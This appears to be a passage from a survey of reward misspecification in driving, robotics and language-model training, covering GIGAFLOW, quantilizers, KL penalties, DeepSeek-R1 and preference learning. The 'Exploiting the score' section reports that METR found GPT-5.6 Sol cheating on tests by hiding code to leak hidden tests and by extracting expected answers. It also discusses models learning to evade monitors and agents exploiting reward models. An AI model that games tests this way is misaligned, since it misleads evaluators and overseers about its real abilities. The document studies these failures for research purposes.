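The strongest case against needing to anchor a policy to human behaviour is GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training method described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The policy trained by driving 1.6 billion kilometres against copies of itself, without any human trajectories. It then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of them built from recordings of real traffic. On one of these it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault. In their own simulator, with every car set to put safety first, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

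The reward covered reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, obeying red lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and call it reward engineering. Nine terms are few for something as complicated as driving, but each is a preference that somebody had to think of, so both descriptions are fair. Training also varied the weights at random from car to car, so the policy met cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who drove against the traffic. That variety may have partly substituted for human data by preventing the cars from relying on a single convention.

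The policy scored 0.62 for realism, better than several imitation methods. Comparing this with the 0.725 from anchored self-play is risky because the two policies were trained on different maps and under different conditions. No study here tests a full GIGAFLOW reward with and without an anchor, which would show how much the anchor adds.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) applied the same method to networks a tenth of the size, using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to run a real car. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction, and penalised any car that crossed it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16 per cent to this manoeuvre and most of the rest to a difference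 between their rule and the benchmark's.

The reward did not cover courtesy to pedestrians, and the cars stopped for someone waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of tests. It did not cover giving way at stop lines either. In 63 tests at junctions and roundabouts, the car on the main road gave way to the car behind the stop line 59 per cent of the time, and hiding the lines changed the outcome only once. There were no collisions in these tests, because the copies of the policy had learned a way to share the junction that differed from the traffic code.

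Sisask and colleagues suggest larger networks, longer training, more reward terms or human data. GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights with what they believe was a similar rule, so scale may help, though they can't say why. The red-light reward is easy to repair, for instance by also penalising cars that drive through the junction during a red light. Giving way is harder, because they have not found a general algorithm for detecting whether a car has given way, and without one a designer can't penalise failures to do so. Demonstrations have a clear advantage here. Even *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which avoids human trajectories, predicts that the most capable real-world policies will combine self-play with human demonstrations, and names KL penalties as one way to do this.

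### Quantilizers

These experiments show that anchoring often helps, but they give no guarantee about harms that nobody measured. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a method that does give such a guarantee, called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the plans the anchor might choose by their written reward, keeps the top-scoring plans that together make up a fraction f of the anchor's probability, and picks one of them at random, with the same relative probabilities as the anchor.

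No plan can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the anchor. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (anchor's expected cost) ÷ f

and this holds whether or not the designer has ever thought of the cost. In the vase room, the anchor breaks the vase on 5 per cent of walks, at 5 points each, for an average cost of 0.25 points. With f at 10 per cent, the average cost can be at most 2.5 points. The robot in fact reaches this limit. The best-scoring tenth contains all the direct walks, which make up 5 per cent of the total, and an equal amount of detours, so the vase breaks half the time. With f at 50 per cent, it breaks on one walk in 10.

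This guarantee is weak for broken vases, which people cause fairly often, but much stronger for disasters that people almost never cause. If a plan drawn from the anchor has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire, a plan drawn from a quantilizer with f at 10 per cent has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

The bound applies when the robot quantilizes whole plans. If it instead quantilizes each of 10 successive decisions, with f at 50 per cent each time, it can make some sequences 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as before. Ranking whole plans avoids this increase but is difficult in a long task, because the robot needs a large sample of complete plans and a reliable way to score them.

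### Where a KL penalty fails

A quantilizer uses only the order of the written rewards. With a KL penalty, their size matters too, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an action. Suppose a fault in the scoring code gives a million points for an action that the anchor takes once in a trillion decisions. A policy that always takes this action has a divergence of ln(10¹²), or about 27.6, so with λ at 1 it loses only 27.6 of the million points. By the formula for p*, λ would have to exceed about 36,000 before the policy took the action less than half the time, and an ordinary reward of 10 points would then have almost no influence. A quantilizer with f at 1 per cent would take the action at most once in 10 billion decisions.

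*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalises this. If errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning roughly that huge errors are not exponentially rarer than large ones, then some policies earn arbitrarily high written reward at a tiny divergence from the anchor while doing no better than it on the intended objective. In the example, a policy that triggers the fault on one decision in a thousand averages an extra 1,000 points with a divergence of only 0.02. But when errors are light-tailed and independent of what the designer values, a KL penalty can allow real gains. A reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for crashing has no heavy tail, which may be one reason the driving experiments went smoothly.

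Another weakness is that the anchor is only a model of human behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a model that accounts for its uncertainty can't assign zero probability to an action just because it hasn't seen anyone take it, and that a policy trained to maximise reward can exploit this.

Suppose all 20 recorded walks in the vase example take the detour. A standard rule for estimating probabilities from few examples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives the direct route 1 chance in 22. With λ at 1, the best policy then breaks the vase on 26 per cent of its walks, although nobody broke it in the recorded ones. After 200 recorded walks the figure falls to about 3.5 per cent. More data fixes this in a familiar room, but the model has no relevant data for an unfamiliar situation, and Cohen and colleagues worry that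 a capable agent will find or create such situations. Taylor's bound has the same gap, since it limits costs relative to the fitted anchor and not to the people the anchor imitates.

Laidlaw and colleagues, who define reward hacking relative to a base policy, propose penalising differences in how often the trained policy and the base policy visit each combination of state and action. The usual penalty compares only the policies' choices within each state. The difference matters for the car that stops for ever on a slip road to keep the average speed up. A stationary car usually stays stationary for the next tenth of a second, even with a human at the wheel, so a penalty on choices applies mainly when the car stops. People spend very little time parked on slip roads, so a penalty on visits continues for as long as the car sits there.

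They would also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, Σ p²/q − 1, which grows much faster when a policy favours something rare. For the policy that triggers the scoring fault once in a thousand decisions, KL is 0.02 and chi-squared is about a million. This divergence also fits their assumption that the two rewards correlate under the base policy. If the correlation is ρ and training raises the written reward by G, then the intended reward rises by at least

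( G − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ) ÷ ρ

with each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the base policy. For a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of 1, a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4 the bound is −0.25, and the policy may have made things worse.

Unlike KL on choices, this divergence cannot be computed directly from the two policies' outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a discriminator to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so the strength of the protection depends on how well the discriminator has learned the difference.

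## Language models trained on reward alone and with demonstrations

A large language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer a question the way a user wants. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on demonstrations (written answers), on a reward, or on both.

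### Supervised fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss for one answer is

− Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. This is behavioural cloning with text as the state. Suppose a recorded answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

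Fine-tuning shares the weaknesses of cloning. The model trains on text that the expert wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) add, in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, that the training loss is stricter than necessary. It trains the model to match how often the expert would write each correct solution, but a maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and a user wants only one of them.

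Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a fairly small known set, which is a strong assumption about how somebody writes. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to such a set. They prove that fitting the demonstrations as closely as possible can fail under this weaker assumption. They also give an algorithm that needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible rules, however many correct answers each question has. Developers still mostly use the ordinary loss.

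OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) helped establish the usual order of training, which is demonstrations first, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on answers that people had written to prompts. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a more recent model trained in the same order, but its demonstrations were tens of thousands of long worked solutions that language models generated and people helped to refine.

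Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, which is one reason to train on demonstrations first. *Cell-o1* (2025) describes using reward alone to train a model that had only been pretrained to solve puzzles about single cells. The model kept producing badly formatted or wrong answers, earned zero or negative rewards and made no meaningful progress. Fine-tuning on worked examples taught it the format and gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

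### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a language model without demonstrations. They started from the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

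The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part checked whether the final answer to a maths problem matched the reference answer, or whether a program passed its tests. The format part checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. Neither part scored the quality of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to score these answers because they had seen models exploit such scorers during long training.

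A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the training in detail. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared the reward of each answer, rᵢ, with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − group mean ) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 point and the others earn 0, Aᵢ is about 1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 would contain a correct answer, so training can stall completely when the starting model is weak.

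DeepSeek-R1-Zero was capable enough at the start to learn from reward alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised its accuracy to 86.7 per cent, far above that of the average human competitor. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward didn't directly favour checking, but checking presumably helped the model reach more correct answers.

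However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. People who ask a question in English expect to be able to follow the reply, but few would think to specify this. Correct answers earned the same written reward, or nearly the same, whether they used one language or mixed two. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in English and Chinese.

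"Reward alone" describes only the last stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code written by people. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was given no curated demonstrations of how to answer, but it had trained on a great many written examples of people working through problems.

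### The same base model with demonstrations

To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages. Guo and colleagues tested each intermediate version.

| Model | Training after the base model | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 | 88.1 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
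| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. AlpacaEval measures how often a second language model rates the model's answers to open-ended requests above reference answers. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics competition.

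Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and won twice as often on AlpacaEval, but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Its AIME score of 59.0 per cent was still far above the base model's 15.6. According to the paper, Dev1 had been trained on demonstrations without reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, so comparing them does not show how demonstrations affect a model that also trains on a reward.

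Much of Dev1's training material also came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. An instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. These demonstrations reflect what people like in an explanation, but R1-Zero had found much of the mathematics in them through reinforcement learning.

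The gap on AlpacaEval may partly come from how the test was run. The judge saw only the summary at the end of each response, and R1-Zero's summaries contained only the final answer. A bare answer is a poor reply to many open-ended requests, even when the reasoning behind it is good.

Dev2 is a fairer comparison for R1-Zero, because both had reinforcement learning on checkable problems and only Dev2 started from demonstrations. Dev2 scored 25 points higher on IF-Eval and 31 higher on AlpacaEval. It scored 4 points lower on AIME and 14 lower on CNMO, but had a higher Codeforces rating for competitive programming, 1,687 against 1,444. The two models also differed in ways besides their starting points. Dev2's reward had an extra term for *language consistency*, the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. Late in its training, R1-Zero could write answers of up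 to 65,536 tokens, twice Dev2's limit, and its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit.

### Whether human examples hold a model back

DeepSeek left out demonstrations partly because of their cost. Guo and colleagues also argue that people's worked answers often omit the reflection and checking that lead to a good solution. A model that copies these answers may never try better ways of reasoning, so the quality of the answers limits its performance.

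Results from later stages only partly support this. The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8 against 77.9), so demonstrations did not prevent a high score there. But R1 remained 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 points behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

R1's lower scores are weak evidence against human examples, because the first set of examples came mostly from R1-Zero's reasoning and already included reflection and checking. R1 also had less computing time, about 41,000 processor-hours compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of the base model on solutions written by people, leave another copy alone, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. The five models in the table don't include such a pair.

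*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned a base model on a set of about 15,000 short worked answers to maths problems before reinforcement learning. After 100 steps of this fine-tuning, the model's later use of checking, backtracking and listing possibilities peaked at a lower level than when reinforcement learning began from the base model. This agrees with DeepSeek's argument, at least for short answers that show little of how the writer found them.

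Longer examples can have the opposite effect. In *G1* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters was trained to solve graph problems, first on a larger model's worked reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. It solved 23.6 per cent of the hardest problems, compared with 13.7 per cent when trained without the examples. On the easiest problems it did slightly worse, solving 95.1 per cent compared with 96.9 per cent. The examples apparently helped most where the model would seldom have found a solution by itself.

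How closely a model copies the demonstrations also matters. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a gentler form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's answers more varied. During later reinforcement learning, this model improved slowly at first but then overtook one given ordinary fine-tuning. These experiments suggest that demonstrations restrict exploration when they are short and the model copies them closely, a narrower claim than DeepSeek's.

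### What survives reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning changes where training starts, but not which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a robot begins as a clone of people who walk round the vase 95 per cent of the time, then trains on the written reward with nothing to keep it close to the cloned behaviour. The direct route still earns 4 points and the detour 2, so with enough training the robot will always take the direct route. The demonstrations can have a lasting effect only if training stops early, the robot never tries the direct route, or both routes earn the same reward.

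DeepSeek penalised the KL divergence from an anchor model, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports a penalty weight of only 0.001. At that weight, an answer that the anchor would give once in a trillion attempts loses about 0.03 points, while a correct answer earns 1. The comparison is rough because the algorithm rescales the rewards. DeepSeek also replaced the anchor with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. Such a penalty slows the model's drift from the demonstrations but does not keep it near them.

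One experiment in the supplement shows that reinforcement learning can weaken a habit learned from demonstrations. DeepSeek took a smaller model that had learned from the same early examples as R1, all cleaned of mixed languages, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model gradually returned to mixing languages unless the reward included the language-consistency term. With the term, it kept to one language, its mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its coding scores fell slightly. The coding result suggests that mixing languages helped the model slightly.

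Instruction following held up better. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems left the IF-Eval score almost unchanged, at 71.7 for Dev1 and 72.0 for Dev2, though the rewards for accuracy and language consistency did not directly reward obeying a user's instructions. On two tests of open-ended requests, the AlpacaEval score rose by about 6 points and the Arena-Hard score fell by about 4. The final R1 did much better on both, but by then its reward included a model of human preferences.

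Later reinforcement learning can therefore remove a preference that appears only in the early demonstrations. DeepSeek had to add its preference for a single language to the reward. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

### Exploiting the score

To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on comparisons that another language model had judged. As training continued, the score from this reward model rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

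Programs that check answers are harder to fool than a learned reward model, but they can also have faults. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as trying to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

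The cheating made it almost impossible to measure what the model could do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) when it left out the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

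OpenAI has acknowledged similar behaviour in its report on GPT-5.6, which mentions instances of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by the trade publication R&D World.

In these tests, a model earned a score without doing the work the score was meant to measure, but the tests do not identify which part of its training caused this. METR notes that the instructions and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. It is therefore unclear whether more demonstrations of honest work would have helped. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

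METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It credits OpenAI with monitoring its models and with not training against their written reasoning, since such training would encourage them to hide their intentions. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A designer who repairs a reward by penalising each exploit a monitor catches runs the same risk, because this also rewards exploits that the monitor misses.

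### Expert answers without a checker

No program can check whether a poem or a financial analysis is good, but plenty of people have written good ones. Fine-tuning can copy these examples, and some newer methods use them to build a reward. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, adapted adversarial imitation to language models. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A language model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
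2. The same model, now acting as a critic, compares this answer with an expert's and decides which is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 point for identifying the expert, and the writer earns 1 point if the critic picks the wrong answer. Each earns part of a point for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

Comparing answers gives a less noisy reward than judging them one at a time, because a critic that sees a single answer can only guess as the writer approaches the expert's standard. Letting the critic declare a tie also reduces guessing. If a tie earns it 0.55 points, one of the values Cai and colleagues tested, the critic scores best by choosing an answer only when it is more than 55 per cent sure. When they removed the tie option, their smallest model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent.

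The method was tested on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general maths problems. In the third task, writing poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned critic | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
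| Countdown, correct answers | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, correct answers | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker available |

On Countdown, the critic gave most of the benefit of a real checker. On DeepMath, fine-tuning on the expert answers did no better than the untuned model, which scored 44.2 per cent, but the same answers were useful as a standard for the critic. This is probably because they give the final result without all the reasoning needed to reach it.

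The poetry result is the most relevant to reward misspecification, because nobody had to write down what makes a poem good. But the critic may rely on a difference that doesn't matter, such as a phrase the expert often uses. The model still lost to the expert three times out of four, and the judge was another language model, whose judgments may differ from people's. Cai and colleagues have not yet tried the method on the largest models.

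A critic trained to tell the expert from the learner may learn to recognise the expert's style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this risk by training the critic to separate good reasoning from bad. The good examples include the learner's own reasoning whenever it reaches the same final answer as the expert, and the bad examples include the expert's reasoning with errors deliberately added. Because both styles appear among the good and the bad examples, recognising style helps the critic little.

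With one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems to 85.8 per cent, against 70.1 for supervised fine-tuning. Across three models and three sets of questions, it did better than fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. That count somewhat favours the method, because Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward in each case and counted the best. On the school maths problems, the version that scored only the end of the reasoning gave the 85.8 per cent, while the version that scored every token gave 38.4.

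The critic remains useful after training. When Fanconi and colleagues used it to choose among 16 answers to each question, accuracy rose by up to 17.4 points, and the critic could often locate the step where the reasoning first went wrong. The method needs no separate checker only because the expert's final answer serves as the check, so it works when correct solutions to a problem should all reach the same number or option. Good poems don't share an answer in this way, so a reward for poetry still has to come from a critic's judgement of the whole text.

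## When demonstrations fall short and what else can supply the missing preferences

A designer who relies on demonstrations needs a demonstrator who can do the task, does it the way they would want a machine to, and encounters the situations the machine will face. When one of these conditions fails, other sources can supply some of the missing preferences.

| Source | What it tells the agent | What it costs |
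|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One acceptable way through the whole task | Someone able to do the task, and a way to record them |
| Comparison of two clips | Which of two behaviours is better | A few seconds of judgement, hundreds or thousands of times |
| Ranked demonstrations | What separates good attempts from poor ones | Several attempts of varying quality, and someone to rank them |
| Side-effect penalty | Which changes would be hard to undo | No human data, but the designer has to choose a weight |
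| Written rule or rubric | Whatever its author thought to write | The writing, and a reliable way to check the result |

### Judging without performing

Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people would recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents from such judgements alone. Their method runs three processes at once:

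1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning trains it on a reward that a neural network predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better, or that they are equal or impossible to compare.
3. The network adjusts its predicted reward to fit all the answers so far.

The network treats an answer as a noisily rational choice between two options:

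P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) ÷ ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. In the vase room, comparing the two routes tells the robot as much as a demonstration, because a demonstrator there also had only two routes to choose from. In a larger room a demonstration would say more, since the demonstrator passed over many routes at once, while a comparison yields at most one bit. In return, the learner doesn't have to guess what the alternatives were.

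With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human answers per game, and the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, but contractors supplied most of the human feedback in the other tests, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

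People have to keep comparing clips while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. The reward network had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and the agents exploited the gaps, as they do with a hand-written reward.

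### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

Comparisons can only rank behavior the agent already produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must survive a long sequence of hazards before scoring, an untrained agent does almost nothing worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore pretrained the agent to imitate an expert's recorded play, then trained it on a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of its play. In most runs, a program made these comparisons by choosing the clip with more game points, so these runs test the method with an unusually consistent judge.

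Comparisons improved on imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard, and without them the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In some runs, the researchers generated extra comparisons automatically by marking the expert's clips as better than the early agent's.

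| Game | Expert's average score | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true game score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
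| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Both agents in the table had the demonstrations. The agent with the learned reward fell short of the expert in six games, and the agent with the true score also fell short in five of those, so much of the shortfall comes from the learning algorithm. In Enduro, a driving game, the expert played so poorly that the demonstrations made the agent worse.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, such exploits didn't last, because clips of them soon came up for comparison and judges marked them down. Continued labelling can correct an exploit that a judge can see in a clip of under two seconds,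 but it is less reassuring for one that looks fine on screen.

Human judges also caused problems. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped a ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Comparisons also don't directly measure how much better one option is. A judge who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10, and the network can learn the difference only from other pairs that fall in between.

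### Clumsy, biased and divided demonstrators

Operating a robot arm from a keyboard is hard. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to teach a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and clear of a block, and many struggled. Even skilled demonstrations can misrepresent what people want. The paper cites earlier work which found that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do themselves, so an accurate recording of a good driver can teach a car to drive too aggressively.

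DemPref uses demonstrations to make a rough estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it. The designer supplies the features, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate from the demonstrations how probable each set of feature weights is. It then asks a person to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing the pairs expected to narrow the estimate most. In a driving simulator, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as good an estimate as 30 comparisons alone. Three demonstrations worked better than one in some tasks but worse with a simulated robot arm, because poor demonstrations made the robot confident about the wrong weights.

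In the study with people, one version of the arm learned from five demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, and the other used DemPref to learn from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged the DemPref version better at the task. The version that learned only from demonstrations often failed even to reach for the goal, because it had given too much weight to avoiding the block and the test placed the block closer. Participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, though, and several complained that they had to wait about 45 seconds for each question.

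Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* why a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. The robot can choose more informative questions if it already has a rough idea of the reward. It doesn't control what a demonstration contains, so a demonstration provides the same information whenever the robot receives it.

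In the vase example, the robot knows after some detours that the vase matters, but it can hardly tell whether the vase is worth 5 points or 50. It can then ask whether the person would rather lose the vase or have the robot walk 20 extra steps. Someone who values the vase at 5 points will almost certainly give it up, and someone who values it at 50 will almost certainly keep it. If the robot had asked its questions first, it might have used several of them to find out that vases matter at all.

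Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. Their argument is sound for one question but weaker for a series, because the robot picks each question for its immediate value, a method they acknowledge has no general guarantee. In 100 simulated runs per task, the advantage was consistent but small.

Neither demonstrations nor comparisons settle what a robot should do when people disagree. Suppose half the demonstrators value the vase at 5 points and half don't care about it. The first group takes the detour 95 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent, which averages to about 54 per cent. A learner that treats them all as one person infers a penalty of about 2.1 points, which matches neither group's view. Pooled comparisons of the two routes would give the same answer. Recording who gave each demonstration lets the learner fit a separate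 reward for each group, but somebody still has to decide which one the robot should follow. Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason their Atari agents often learned less from human answers than from a program's.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

A method that explains demonstrations as nearly optimal will reproduce their faults. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead looked for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, takes recordings ranked from worst to best and trains a network to give higher totals to the better ones, by minimising

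− Σ ln [ exp(r_better) ÷ ( exp(r_better) + exp(r_worse) ) ]

over pairs of recordings, or of short pieces cut from them. If walks of 14, 11 and 8 steps rank in that order, the network can learn that each step is bad, and reinforcement learning can then look for a walk shorter than any recorded. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any single demonstration, can't explain a ranking.

Given 12 recordings per game from partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. The exception was Hero, where the best recording scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. When online workers ranked the recordings instead, they ordered 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. With correctly ranked recordings of novice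 human players, it beat the best human in three of five games.

The highest multiple came in Q\*bert, where T-REX scored 32,346 against 800. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward extrapolated badly there. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which no recording contained but which happened to earn real points.

Such luck is not a reliable way to preserve unwritten preferences. If the three ranked walks all go round the vase, the ranking contains no evidence about vases, because it compares the walks only with each other. The shortest walk takes 6 steps and breaks the vase, and an agent whose reward penalises only steps will take it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would have compared the detours with the direct route and detected that everyone avoided it.

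Adding a recording of a failure fixes this. Suppose someone records a 6-step walk that breaks the vase, and ranks it below the 8-step walk but above the 14-step one. If each step loses 1 point, a reward function that fits the ranking must deduct between 2 and 8 points for breaking the vase. Ranked failures can therefore supply what uniformly careful demonstrations leave out, provided someone is willing to record failures, either in person or in a simulator.

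### Dangers that no recording contains

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to record. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that learns to merge from demonstrations among ordinary drivers, then meets an aggressive driver and crashes because it merges the way it was shown. Asking people to compare behaviors helps only with dangers that arise in training. If the agent does something dangerous in a simulator, a person can rate that behavior lower than a safer alternative without anyone being hurt.

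A general penalty for side effects needs no examples of any particular danger. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalises an agent for putting states out of reach:

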